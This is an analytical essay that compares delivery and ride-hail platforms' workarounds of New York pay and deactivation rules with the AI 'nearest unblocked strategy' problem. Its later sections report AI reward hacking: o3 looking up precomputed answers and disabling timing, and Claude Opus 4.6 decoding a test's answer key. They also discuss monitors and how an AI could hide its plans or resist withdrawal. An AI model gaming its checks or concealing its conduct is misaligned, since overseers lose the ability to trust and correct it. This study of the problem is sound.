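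Motoclick's refusal to pay for waiting is an open violation. The rule covers the company, which argues that the law is invalid, not that its conduct falls outside the wording. Whether anyone else used Motoclick as a workaround depends on who chose it. If a big app deliberately sent its overflow there, it did roughly what Grubhub did with Relay, except that Motoclick had no exemption. The evidence for this is the word of a company with an obvious interest in sharing the blame. Uber says the restaurants or their software chose the cheapest courier available, in which case couriers could have been underpaid without anyone intending it.

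In either case, apps still gain by sending orders to whichever firm ignores the rule. John De Vito, a lawyer for the department, testified that Motoclick's market share would grow as long as apps could subcontract to underpaid workers. Motoclick says its share is 2%.

### Earnings, access and deactivation by October 2026

The department published an update on the pay rule in October 2026. Companies had paid couriers around $2 billion more since the rule took effect, according to *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026). DCWP's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* reports city figures from July showing that couriers earned $27.32 an hour including tips, up from $10.48 in December 2023. Weekly orders rose by about 27% over the same period. The extra $2 billion would come to $25,000 for each of the city's roughly 80,000 couriers, but turnover is high,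 so more people than that shared the money. DoorDash alone agreed in September to compensate some 260,000 people whom it had underpaid or paid late, according to *DoorDash to pay $131.5 million to delivery workers, admitting it ‘screwed up’* (Wuthmann, 2026).

The department also found that couriers still lacked safety standards, secure work and regular schedules. Apps can deactivate couriers permanently or temporarily lock them out of scheduling shifts. One courier told Relay that a car had hit him, and Relay deactivated his account. DoorDash told another he was not driving fast enough, then removed him. The department thinks the threat of deactivation pushes couriers to rush and take risks in traffic.

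Companies could already deactivate couriers before 2023, so deactivation did not replace unpaid waiting. But the pay rule probably made deactivation more useful to them, because a slow courier used to cost a company very little and now costs it the minimum pay rate for every extra minute.

| Practice | Began | City's response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip requests moved after checkout | about December 2023 | tipping laws, January 2026 | about 25 months |
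| Grubhub orders sent to Relay | January 2024 | settlement, June 2025 | about 17 months |
| Grocery couriers left out of the rule | from the start | extension, January 2026 | about 25 months |
| Motoclick's unpaid waiting | complaints by February 2024 | lawsuit, January 2026 | about 23 months, case open in July 2026 |
| Opaque deactivation | before the rule | new law due January 2027 | more than three years |

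On pay, the rounds of correction seem to be converging. The tip changes cost couriers at most about a quarter of what they gained from the rule, Grubhub's arrangement was worth a few million dollars a year, and Motoclick is small. Nobody has reported a new way of depressing tips since January. On access to work and job security, the rounds are not converging. A minimum hourly rate doesn't measure whether a courier can get hours, and the October update came nearly three years after the rule.

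The sequence is also weaker evidence of recurrence than one might expect from the number of rounds. The tip changes, the shift limits and the arrangement with Relay all began within a few weeks of the rule, so they were simultaneous responses to a single law, whereas in Yudkowsky's story each new plan follows the patch on the previous one. The nearest equivalent in New York would be Grubhub turning to another cheap subcontractor after it lost Relay. Motoclick's account of its overflow orders is slight evidence of something similar among the big apps, but Motoclick was already operating in 2022 and Grubhub denies dealing with it.

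### When courts stop a correction

In July 2026 a federal judge blocked Local Law 52, the city's law on deactivating Uber and Lyft drivers. It would have required 14 days' notice before a deactivation, except after egregious misconduct, and could have forced the companies to take back drivers removed without notice since 2019. The City Council had passed it over the veto of Mayor Eric Adams, who thought it would create an expensive new bureaucracy. Uber and Lyft each sued in June. They objected to giving accused drivers the details of passengers' complaints, and to the higher standard of proof the companies would have to meet if drivers challenged a removal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026).

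Judge Gregory Woods ruled a week before the law was due to take effect. He found that the companies were likely to show that it severely impaired their contracts with drivers. The US Constitution permits such impairment only for a broader social or economic purpose, and in his view the law protected "a narrow class of drivers" (Wiessner, 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*). The block lasts while the case continues, unless the appeals court grants the unions' request to lift it.

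The ruling is already affecting the next correction, a similar law for delivery couriers due to take effect in January 2027. It requires companies to try lesser penalties before permanently removing a courier, to give 120 days' notice and a reason, and to provide an independent appeal. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October to stop it, and Amazon cited the July decision on what it called the "nearly identical companion law". Deactivation is rare by the companies' own figures, which Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, gives as about 5% a year at Instacart (some 600 people) and 2.9% at Amazon (about 2,100).

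Uber argues in its complaint that when it removes a courier for fraud, it does not explain the decision in detail because couriers could use the information to evade its fraud detection. This reverses the usual roles, since Uber is now the rule-maker and expects couriers to find a nearby method that its rule misses.

Even if the courier law survives, companies will still be able to lock couriers out temporarily without explaining why, because the council weakened the bill before passing it. An obvious workaround would be to keep renewing a temporary lockout. Levine told Lebowitz that he would not be surprised if companies found new ways around the protections, and that the city was prepared to respond.

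Courts allowed most of the corrections. Judges let the tipping laws take effect, and the pay rule survived the original lawsuits with a five-month delay and an exemption for Relay. Blocking a law can be the right decision, since a badly drafted deactivation law could keep dangerous drivers on the road. But drivers go without the blocked law's protections, and the city has to win an appeal or draft a new law before it can try again.

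### What correction depends on

New York has been able to keep correcting its rule partly because it can see what the companies do. Apps must report pay data every month, and the department used these reports to measure the rule's effect and catch Motoclick. DoorDash's September settlement adds three years of monthly pay data, according to Wuthmann. But the reports come from the companies, and Motoclick now disputes its own. They also cover only what the department asks for, and the public learned the purpose of Grubhub's arrangement with Relay from leaked documents, nine months after the arrangement ended. The programmers in the happiness story have an easier task, because they can read the AI's plans before it acts.

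The city must also be able to change the rule. So far it has kept that power despite the lawsuits and the millions of dollars that app companies spent in 2025 to influence who would make the next correction. The companies spent the money on City Council races and in support of Andrew Cuomo, the main opponent of Zohran Mamdani, who won the mayoral race.

A slow regulator can manage as long as companies' abilities change little while it works. Lockouts, tip prompts and subcontracting are old techniques, and in 2025 the city was still dealing with the ones companies had used in 2023. Overseers of AI systems have less time. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time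 a task takes a skilled person, and the estimate is based on tasks, mostly in software, that a system completes half the time.

The city took a little over 14 months to respond to the Uber and Lyft lockouts of 2024 with its amended driver formula. At METR's rate, the length of tasks an AI system can manage would double four times in that period, for example from one hour to 16 hours. The tipping laws took about 25 months, enough for seven doublings, or a more than 100-fold increase. Counting from Uber's first restrictions in 2019 gives six years, or 20 doublings, which would multiply task length about a million times. The trend is unlikely to hold for that long, but an AI regulator working at the city's pace would be correcting a system that had already been replaced.

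The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because AI developers do not have to pass a law or win a lawsuit before they retrain a model. If a developer notices a problem and fixes it within a month, task length grows by only about 21% in the meantime. The risk is that a problem goes unnoticed for longer. In seven months, task length roughly quadruples, and the department needed about two years to publish its estimate of what the tip changes had cost. Task length is also only a rough indicator of how good a system is at finding options that its overseers have missed, which is the ability that matters here.

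In the happiness story, the AI accepts every edit until it is beyond the programmers' control. Nothing in the New York record resembles this. Delivery companies resisted publicly from the start, with limited success, beginning with lawsuits filed before the pay rule took effect. The city can therefore use each round to judge how much resistance to expect in the next. The programmers have only a series of edits that worked, which would look the same whether or not the AI was about to escape their control.

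## Human planners and machine search

The managers and lawyers who respond to a pay rule like New York's know that it exists to raise workers' earnings, and they choose a response with that in mind. Yudkowsky's argument is about machines whose makers cannot fully state what they value. This difference limits what the platform cases can show, since a rule may fail because regulators cannot express what they want, or because a company fully understands them and has no reason to care.

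### Motive and specification

Two hypothetical cases help to tell these failures apart. The specification is at fault if a company that wanted to honour a rule's purpose, but knew only its wording, would still go wrong. The company lacks the motive to honour that purpose if it would carry on as before even after the rule's authors had explained it in full.

Armstrong's reasoning about managers suggests that explaining the purpose of the rules would have changed very little in the platform cases. In an internal email, Grubhub gave limiting driver pay costs as its reason for sending orders to Relay, and nobody there could have thought the city wanted that. Deliveroo gave its riders the right to send a substitute about two weeks before a hearing where the deciding question was whether they had to do the work personally. Glovo's lawyers defended free log-in using the criteria from the ruling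 against the company.

The AI in the happiness story also makes plans, and it may know that its programmers would object to cocaine as much as to heroin. It plans to hand out cocaine anyway because its objective is happiness, not the programmers' approval. The programmers gave the AI the wrong motive by misspecifying that objective. Lawmakers, by contrast, did not give Uber its profit motive, which existed before the pay rule.

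The platform record is therefore decent evidence of what happens once an agent has the wrong objective and other people are trying to constrain it with rules. It is much weaker evidence about whether developers could have given a machine the right objective in the first place, which is the question behind Arbital's precondition that people lack an exact specification of what they value.

### What the rule-makers failed to foresee

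Lawmakers mostly did not struggle to say what they wanted, which limits what the platform cases can show about specification. In New York, taxi commission officials knew what they wanted from the driver pay formula and had identified the workaround in advance, but the formula's cushion against lockouts failed because the commission got the arithmetic wrong.

The gap that let delivery apps move their tip requests is a better example of poor foresight, but the fix was easy to describe once the problem was visible. Officials might find such gaps sooner if they had an AI system search draft rules for exploits, much as *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes for old versions of real regulations.

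In California, the wording did its job, and the companies had the law replaced instead. No improvement in drafting would have helped with that.

Deliveroo's substitution clause is the strongest evidence that the concept of an employee is hard to specify. The highest courts of the Netherlands and Britain were both supposed to look at the facts of the work, yet they reached opposite conclusions about similar clauses. If senior judges disagree about whether an unused right makes somebody self-employed, a company acting in good faith could also get it wrong. But Deliveroo's timing makes good faith a less likely explanation for the clause.

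Status rules therefore carry some evidence about specification, and pay rules carry very little.

### Three kinds of AI system

AI systems also differ in how they arrive at a workaround. Some of the best-known early examples of reward hacking came from systems that learned by trial and error. Rogero (2026) describes two in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: a simulated boat that sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race, and a simulated claw that fooled a human judge by hovering in front of the ball it was supposed to grab. Such systems found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training reinforced it. These were purely failures of specification. The boat's software, for instance, had no general knowledge of what a race was, so nobody could have explained the purpose to it.

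Language models can often describe a task's purpose and still act against it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program instead looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and disabled the step needed for accurate timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this kind of plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

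METR also tried making the intention clearer on another task, with 20 attempts for each version of the instructions. The results, which Rogero reprints, were as follows:

| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

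The gap between 70% and 80% is only two runs. The explanations had almost no effect, so o3 fails the same test as the platforms. Some cases were less clear, because on certain tasks o3 reliably judged that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR suggests that models may treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. The behaviour occurred in only 0.7% of runs in METR's broader set of tasks, but was more than 43 times as common in a set where the model could read the whole scoring function.

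People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

An agent that plans can find more complex workarounds, because it takes steps that are useful only as preparation for later ones. In March 2026, according to Rogero, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-research test it was taking, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. A system that learned only by stumbling on rewards would be very unlikely to find that sequence of steps.

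| | Can state the purpose | Chooses by comparing likely results | Would an explanation of the purpose help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error learner | no | no | no, it could not use one |
| Language model like o3 | yes | unclear | hardly at all, in METR's test |
| Planning agent | usually | yes | only if its objective gives the purpose some weight |
| Platform company | yes | yes | very little |

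A platform company most resembles the planning agent because it knows what the rule is for, compares several responses, estimates how regulators and courts will react, and carries out its choice over months. The company resembles o3 less, although both disregard a purpose they can state. o3 described its exploits openly in its output, whereas the public learned only from leaked documents why Grubhub used Relay. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so its cheating was probably behaviour carried over from training.

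Companies can also end up with a workaround that nobody planned, as may have happened with Motoclick's overflow orders. A market that favours the cheapest courier firm can select one that underpays, much as training selected the boat's circling. But most of the platforms' documented workarounds have a named decision-maker, a date and a stated or leaked reason.

The difference between human planners and machines has narrowed since the circling boat, because AI agents increasingly write out reasons for their exploits before carrying them out. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The platforms are a closer comparison for these agents than for the boat, and they weaken the common hope that an advanced AI clever enough to understand what people mean will do it.

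### When people choose loopholes

Psychologists have studied the same choice in children. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. Parents said that 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past. The behaviour typically began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight and faded from about nine or ten. One child, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to another couch, which is a clear case of the nearest unblocked strategy.

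The researchers suspected that loopholes are attractive because they have milder consequences than refusal. They asked 55 adults to read nine short stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused or found a loophole, and to rate the consequences on a four-point scale. The adults expected a child who used a loophole to get into less trouble than one who refused, by about two-thirds of a point, and the parent to be less upset and more amused. In a pilot, 20 children aged four to ten also expected less trouble for loopholes. *Learning Loopholes*, a larger set of studies with 733 participants, found the same pattern. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'* adds that four-year-olds in this research saw no difference between a loophole and a refusal, and that children could reliably invent loopholes on demand by age eight.

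The discount has limits. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults stories about other adults and had them rate the expected trouble from 0 to 10. Half read about ordinary requests. In one story, a housemate tells Omar to stop bouncing his basketball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. The other half read about moral wrongs. In one of these, Finn steals a parcel from a neighbour's porch, and when a friend tells him to put it back, he does but takes a different one.

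For ordinary requests, refusal led to about 5.4 points more trouble than obedience, and using a loophole reduced that gap by 1.1 points, or roughly a fifth. For moral wrongs, a loophole reduced the 5.3-point gap by 0.25, too little to distinguish from zero. When another 150 adults compared refusal with a loophole directly, they tended to pick refusal as worse, though by a smaller margin for moral wrongs.

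In *Loopholes* (2025), the group's later article in *Cognition*, people expected others to use loopholes most when goals conflict and refusing would have serious consequences. People also used them mostly with equals or with those who had power over them. A company facing a regulator meets all of these conditions.

A company's choice depends on how much less regulators penalize workarounds than open refusal. Suppose that ignoring a pay rule is worth 100 to a company and a workaround preserves 80 of that. If regulators take 60 for open refusal and 20 for a workaround, refusal leaves the company with 40 and the workaround leaves it with 60. If they take 60 in both cases, the workaround leaves only 20, so open refusal is better. Obedience, which is worth nothing in this example, is the best choice only when both penalties exceed the gains. None of the studies involved companies, though, and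 people's guesses about how angry a parent will get may be a poor guide to how a legal department makes decisions.

*Loopholes*, a 2021 workshop paper by Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues in the same research group, proposes how a person finds a loophole. A listener first works out what the speaker wants. If doing it would leave the listener badly off, they begin a "loophole search", reconsidering the other things the words could mean and giving more weight to the useful ones. People thus start from the purpose and fall back on the literal wording, whereas the circling boat had only a literal instruction, its score. For that reason, the 2025 article warns that machines do not wilfully misunderstand goals "any more than a bridge is lazy by virtue of falling down", and *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children and Large Language Models*, by Murthy, Bridgers and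 colleagues, calls talk of AI exploiting loopholes an anthropomorphization.

Later language models make this distinction less clear. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many gold rings or other objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". All but the smallest models identified that the user wanted more than one. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B still gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials, and described the word as ambiguous in its written reasoning. Several other models, including those trained to reason at length, gave more than one.

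Unlike people, the models that used the loophole gave away one object whether they had ten or 10,000, and whether it was a paper clip or a sports car. The researchers also tested the models on 36 of Bridgers and colleagues' stories, in which the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. Rank had no consistent effect on the models' use of loopholes, though it does affect people's. Companies also respond to costs, as Uber did when it withdrew its California app features once the law that prompted them was no longer a threat.

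The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence of motive. The researchers supplied the selfish goal in the instructions, so the results show that models can exploit an ambiguity, not that they tend to. In the tax law version, which is closest to a company's situation, most of the stronger models predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay less, so finding a low tax bill did not disregard the law's purpose as they interpreted it.

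### Are corporations a good analogy for advanced AI?

People have long compared companies to machines in arguments about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Companies pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things no individual can. Some people conclude that companies are already a danger of the same kind, others that superintelligence need not be frightening because companies have mostly made the world richer, and others that the methods for keeping companies in check might work on AI.

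Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* rejects the first two conclusions and gives reasons to doubt the third. Companies are superhuman only at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a better airliner than any single engineer, but in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have played Go little better than its strongest player. Companies also think no faster than their staff and rarely improve their own ways of thinking. An outsider can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following.

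Adding people does little to improve a company's strategy. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the company always uses the best idea. The best idea averages about 125 with 100 people and about 132 with 1,000. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and a manager has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator at first took for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, but a committee of Go players would probably have rejected it.

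Platform workarounds are also limited to what people can think of. Human managers proposed and approved lockouts, subcontracting and substitution clauses, so a human regulator could have thought of them too, and the commission did think of lockouts. Overseers would find it much harder to specify constraints for an AI system that could find options nobody had imagined. In this respect, the platform record probably makes the AI problem look easier than it is.

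Companies also react slowly, which gives governments time to respond. A company can do more at once by splitting work among more employees, but each decision still has to go through people who read, meet and argue at human speed.

A different objection is that a company is made up of people who want different things, so it has no single objective to compare with an AI's. Arbital notes that executives may forgo company profit because they fear personal legal liability. If a company gained by having a rival's chief executive killed, most of the gain would go to people other than the one who took the legal risk. Even a tobacco company consists of humans who would object to being turned into paperclips, as humanity is in a well-known thought experiment about an AI that maximises paperclip production.

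*AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*, a post on an AI safety forum, illustrates this conflict with an executive who owns 1% of a company. Creating new value worth 1% of the company earns the executive 0.01% of the company's worth. Taking over another executive's 1% share, in a struggle that destroys 1% of the company, earns 0.98%, almost a hundred times as much.

The post nevertheless treats companies as a useful test bed. It argues that an employee who destroys documentation to become irreplaceable resembles an AI component that pursues its own goal. Any scheme for aligning such components should therefore work on employees too, or its designers should be able to explain why not. One commenter replied that modelling an AI as a group of humans invites an anthropomorphized and probably wrong answer. For example, humans get bored, while AI systems overfit, meaning that they learn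 quirks of their training data that do not hold elsewhere. The commenter made an exception for AI systems trained to imitate humans.

The objection about mixed goals is weaker for platforms than for companies in general, because investors and senior managers usually agree on cutting labour costs. There is still some evidence of conflict inside these companies. Former Grubhub employees talked to reporters about the arrangement with Relay, and the Glovo founder's personal risk of prosecution may have affected when the company decided to employ its riders.

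A company whose managers wanted to honour a pay rule would be a better test of specification than any of these. A driver-owned ride-hailing app would have no reason to leave waiting time unpaid, so if New York's formula still produced lockouts or long waitlists there, the formula would be at fault.

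## Fines, courts and reputation as limits on firms

A company that does not care about a pay rule's purpose may still obey the rule because the consequences of breaking it are too severe. The likely consequences help to explain why some platforms chose workarounds and others complied.

### The expected cost of a workaround

A company can estimate what each of its options would earn after allowing for possible trouble:

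expected return = profit − (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) − loss of reputation

In an invented example, the penalty is a fine of 20, and reputation plays no part.

| Option | Profit | Chance of a fine | Expected return | Chance if courts judge by purpose | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open violation | 12 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| Workaround | 9 | 10% | 7 | 50% | −1 |
| Compliance | 5 | 0% | 5 | 0% | 5 |

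At first the company chooses the workaround, which earns less than open violation but rarely leads to a fine. Courts then start to judge by the law's purpose, as the UK Supreme Court did in Uber's case, which makes the workaround as risky as open violation. The company then complies, although it wants profit as much as before.

A fine can itself lead a company to use a workaround. With no fine, this company would break the rule openly and earn 12. If its extra profit comes entirely out of workers' pay, open violation costs workers 7 compared with compliance, and the workaround costs them 4. With the fine, workers therefore recover less than half of what the rule was meant to give them. Raising the fine may not help. At the original risks, the workaround is the company's best choice for any fine between 7.5 and 40, so a city that doubled its fine from 15 to 30 would see no change.

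Deterrence can also end the search for workarounds. With a fine of 20, this workaround beats compliance only while its risk stays below 20%. Courts that look at purpose raise the risk of similar workarounds at once, including ones the company hasn't thought of yet, so it gains little by paying lawyers to find another. But if compliance earned only 1, the company would respond to such courts by returning to open violation, which still returns 2.

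Arbital's passage on human conduct applies to people who expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of a law. That condition is stricter than necessary, since the company in the example keeps the workaround until the expected penalty exceeds 4. But it does mean that the entry's human evidence comes from places where deterrence is weak. Some platforms faced weak deterrence. The tribunal in Deliveroo's case called a clause written to defeat the union's claim "permissible", and Grubhub's settlement let it keep what it had saved through Relay. Glovo, however, was fined more than €200 million.

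Regulators can also target the profit from a workaround directly. In the invented lockout example, each idle hour removed saved the companies more than $200, so a three-hour lockout would have been profitable even if the city had collected its $500 fine every time. Fixing the divisors was probably the stronger deterrent.

### What New York has collected

On 30 January 2026, New York City announced settlements with Uber Eats and two smaller delivery apps, HungryPanda and Fantuan, worth about $5.2 million in total. DoorDash's settlement, on 22 September, was about 25 times as large. The figures come from BK Reader, Streetsblog NYC's *The Mamdani Effect* (2026) and NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026).

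| Company | Paid to workers | Workers | Penalties and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber Eats | $3,150,000 | 48,602 | $350,000 |
| HungryPanda | $1,068,672 | more than 1,000 | about $106,000 |
| Fantuan | about $468,000 | 285 | about $52,000 |
| DoorDash | more than $115 million | more than 260,000 | more than $16 million |

HungryPanda openly violated the minimum rate, ignoring it for about five weeks after it took effect. One of its couriers earned $7.84 an hour when the minimum was $17.96. By contrast, the city called Uber Eats "mostly compliant" because it had underpaid couriers only in weeks when a customer's order was cancelled. Levine (2026) said in *DCWP Commissioner Levine Delivers Remarks Announcing Settlements with Uber, Fantuan, and HungryPanda* that Uber would also offer up to 10,000 wrongfully deactivated couriers the chance to return.

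Whether a violation is profitable depends on how much the company gained by underpaying, not on the company's size. Uber says the $3.5 million it agreed to pay was more than it owed. That sum is small compared with the revenue of its delivery business, which took in more than $3.4 billion in a single quarter of 2025, or $3.5 million in a little over two hours.

Most of DoorDash's payment resolved a dispute over how to interpret the rule. According to Claims Journal's *DoorDash to Pay $132 Million in NYC Over Missing Wages* (2026), more than $83 million settled a disagreement with the city about waiting time for couriers who were in New Jersey or on Long Island but available for orders in the city. Another $12.3 million went to couriers whom DoorDash had underpaid or paid late because of invalid bank details.

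The dispute over waiting time could have been an honest disagreement or a workaround. How much the $83 million deters firms depends on how the city calculated it. If the sum covers only the pay couriers were owed under the city's interpretation, DoorDash lost little beyond the fines by trying its own interpretation first. If it also includes damages, DoorDash would have done better to follow the city's interpretation from the start.

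The terms are punitive for wages that DoorDash never paid, since a courier owed $1,000 receives $3,000. If a company that is caught must pay back $3 for every $1 it deliberately withheld, withholding wages loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three, even before any fine.

ABC News' *DoorDash to pay $131M for underpaying delivery workers in New York City* (2026) reports that DoorDash blamed many of the errors on "technical bugs" or complicated deliveries, such as those that crossed the city boundary or were cancelled. Some of the figures fit that account, since 65% of the couriers with missing pay were short by $1 or less. After going through records of 110 million working hours, investigators also found that the company had left certain delivery and on-call hours out of its calculations, according to Giacomazzo's *DoorDash to Pay $131.5M*.

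### Whether penalties change conduct

The January settlements could not have stopped the conduct they punished, because it had already ended. Fantuan's underpayment ended in February 2024 and HungryPanda's in January 2024, about two years before the city announced the deals. Uber says it corrected its error as soon as the city notified it, in August 2024. The expectation of a fine may have made all three companies act sooner, though a letter from the city seems to have been enough for Uber.

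DoorDash has settled many cases. It paid $5.3 million over deliveries made between 2016 and 2020, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco secures over $5 million settlement for DoorDash workers*. It agreed to pay New York State $16.8 million in February 2025 and Chicago $18 million that November, the latter in a case about deceptive practices towards restaurants, customers and drivers (City of Chicago's *Johnson Administration Reaches $18 Million Settlement With DoorDash Over Deceptive Business Practices* (2025)). These settlements are weak evidence that settling doesn't deter the company, because the cases concern different laws and some of the conduct predates all the settlements.

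The only two cases here brought under a single law are Seattle's investigations of DoorDash over paid sick leave for gig workers. The first ended in 2021 with about $145,000 for 891 workers, or roughly $163 each. The City of Seattle (2023) announced the result of the second. A second case may mean that the first payment was too small to make the company careful, but the city may also have been watching DoorDash more closely after the first.

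Lorelei Salas, who used to run New York's worker protection department, thinks its small staff encourages companies to risk breaking the rules. She told Streetsblog NYC that without visible enforcement, some businesses take the risk and see penalties as "the cost of doing business". In the invented example, cutting the chance of catching an open violation from 50% to 25% makes the violation as profitable as the workaround. Below 25%, open violation is the most profitable choice.

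The DoorDash settlement is meant to raise that chance. The city is working with the Workers Justice Project, a workers' group, and the Workers' Algorithm Observatory at Princeton on software that will let couriers send their trip and earnings data straight to the department. This will give the city a source of evidence that the company doesn't control.

Companies can also try to influence who enforces the rules. DoorDash spent about $1.4 million opposing Mamdani, who had promised to regulate delivery apps, in the 2025 mayoral race, according to *DoorDash Spent $1.4 Million Trying to Stop Mamdani From Becoming Mayor* (Bose and Hanzlik-Barend, 2026). Of that, $1 million went to a group that spent $31 million on the election. The company didn't comment on its reasons and could not have known what it would later pay. Still, against a bill of $131.5 million, spending $1.4 million is worthwhile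 if it lowers the chance of having to pay by just over one percentage point.

### Reputation

Bad publicity can change a firm's behaviour faster than a fine. Between May 2017 and September 2019, DoorDash used customers' tips to cover part of the pay it had guaranteed to couriers. If an order had guaranteed pay of $10 and the customer tipped $3, DoorDash paid only $7 itself (Insurance Journal, *DoorDash to Pay $16.8 Million in Back Pay to New York Couriers*, 2025). It ended the practice shortly after press coverage in the summer of 2019 caused a public outcry, more than five years before its settlement with New York State. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part, but publicity seems the more likely cause.

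Publicity achieved much less after DoorDash and Uber Eats moved their tip prompts in December 2023. Customers tipped 64% less and paid about 45% more in fees per order, according to a Bloomberg analysis of 2024 data reprinted by Claims Journal. The practice continued until New York City's tipping laws ended it. DCWP estimates that those laws had returned $104 million in tips to couriers by July 2026.

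The difference may depend on who felt cheated. In 2019, customers discovered that their tips were saving the company money. After 2023, couriers bore the loss, while customers saw a smaller total at checkout. If that explains it, reputation protects workers mainly when customers also feel cheated, which workarounds on pay rarely cause.

Politicians may be able to make workarounds more damaging to firms by presenting them as moral wrongs. The discount for loopholes that Parece and colleagues measured almost disappeared when a moral wrong was at stake. Mamdani and his deputies call underpayment "wage theft", and if customers come to agree, a workaround may damage a company's reputation almost as much as an open violation. DoorDash's apology, "Simply put, we screwed up", suggests that it cares about its reputation, although it apologised for mistakes and not for its reading of the waiting-time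 rule.

### What restrains an AI system

In Yudkowsky's happiness story, the penalty is part of the AI's objective, so the AI resembles a company that is always fined for open violation and never fined for a workaround. With the numbers in the table, open violation would return −8 and the workaround 9. Arbital's condition always holds for this AI because of how its objective is defined, but only for some companies some of the time.

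In real training, the person or program that scores a model can penalise only what it catches, so the chance of a penalty still matters. A scorer that judges behaviour by the purpose of a rule can penalise a workaround that is not on any list of banned behaviour. Developers can also run the same system under many different penalties and compare the results, which no city can do with Uber.

A fine, however, makes one way of pursuing a company's objective more expensive without changing the objective, whereas a training penalty changes the model itself. If that change generalises well, the model will avoid workarounds even when nobody is checking, which is more than a fine can achieve. If it generalises badly, the model will avoid only the behaviour the scorer could catch, and after training there may be nothing left to deter it. In METR's tests, o3 had no reward to gain by cheating, so no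 fine could have made cheating unprofitable.

Monitoring an AI model is like inspecting a firm. New York's investigation of DoorDash began with complaints from dozens of couriers, and the city then needed DoorDash's pay data to see the full extent of the problem. A developer can record everything a model does and, in principle, check an action before it takes effect. But a monitor that looks only for known kinds of misbehaviour is unlikely to detect a new kind, and a low chance of detection also makes workarounds attractive to companies.

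Withdrawing an AI model from use is like closing a business, as New York has asked a court to do with Motoclick, except that the developer doesn't need a judge's permission. The threat of withdrawal deters only a system with the goal of staying in use, and that goal also gives it a reason to hide its conduct or prevent the withdrawal. Larger penalties strengthen that reason. For example, cutting the chance of getting caught by ten percentage points reduces the expected fine by 2 if the fine is 20, and by 20 if the fine is 200.

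AI systems are arguably less restrained than companies. A model has no money to lose, no licence of its own and no executives who fear prison. The developer bears the fines and bad publicity, so these affect the model only through how the developer responds. Arbital warns that developers have a short-term incentive to make today's system show no visible problems, and a patch that hides a fault can achieve that. A company's staff can also speak out, as Grubhub's former employees did, whereas a model may have no colleague who objects.

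The argument that AI systems are more restrained than firms rests on developers' power over them. DoorDash could sue the city, appeal and pay for election advertising, whereas a developer can retrain a model without its consent and restrict it to approved actions. One commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* thought that the people who patch chatbots know them well enough to judge when to fix the model itself. A regulator who sees that a company's objective is the problem cannot directly change it.

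This second case seems stronger for a system that developers can monitor and retrain. New York had no such powers over Grubhub. But a company faces courts, customers, reporters and its own staff, and if one of them misses a violation, another may still catch it. One developer controls most of the restraints on an AI system, and they depend on the system's cooperation. According to Arbital, the happiness story might end safely if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, deceived nobody and let the programmers keep editing it. An AI that learned to hide its plans would escape the monitoring, and its developers would then have no reason to retrain or withdraw it.

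## What AI systems do when a rule blocks them

Developers' ability to restrain an AI system depends partly on what the system does when a new rule blocks its preferred option. Observations of this behaviour go back to the early 1980s, and several experiments from 2026 test it directly, so there is no need to infer it from how companies behave.

### Eurisko and the wargame organisers

An early case is Eurisko, the program whose trick with warships and fuel tenders led wargame organisers to change their rules. In *EURISKO*, his own 1983 account, Lenat writes that each player had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of up to 100 ships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game. Eurisko then simulated battles between candidate fleets and drew design rules from the winners.

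Most players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the 1981 US tournament, although Lenat had never played the game. The fleet also included a tiny ship that opponents could almost never hit. If a battle went badly, that ship could stay in the battle alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would in effect start again.

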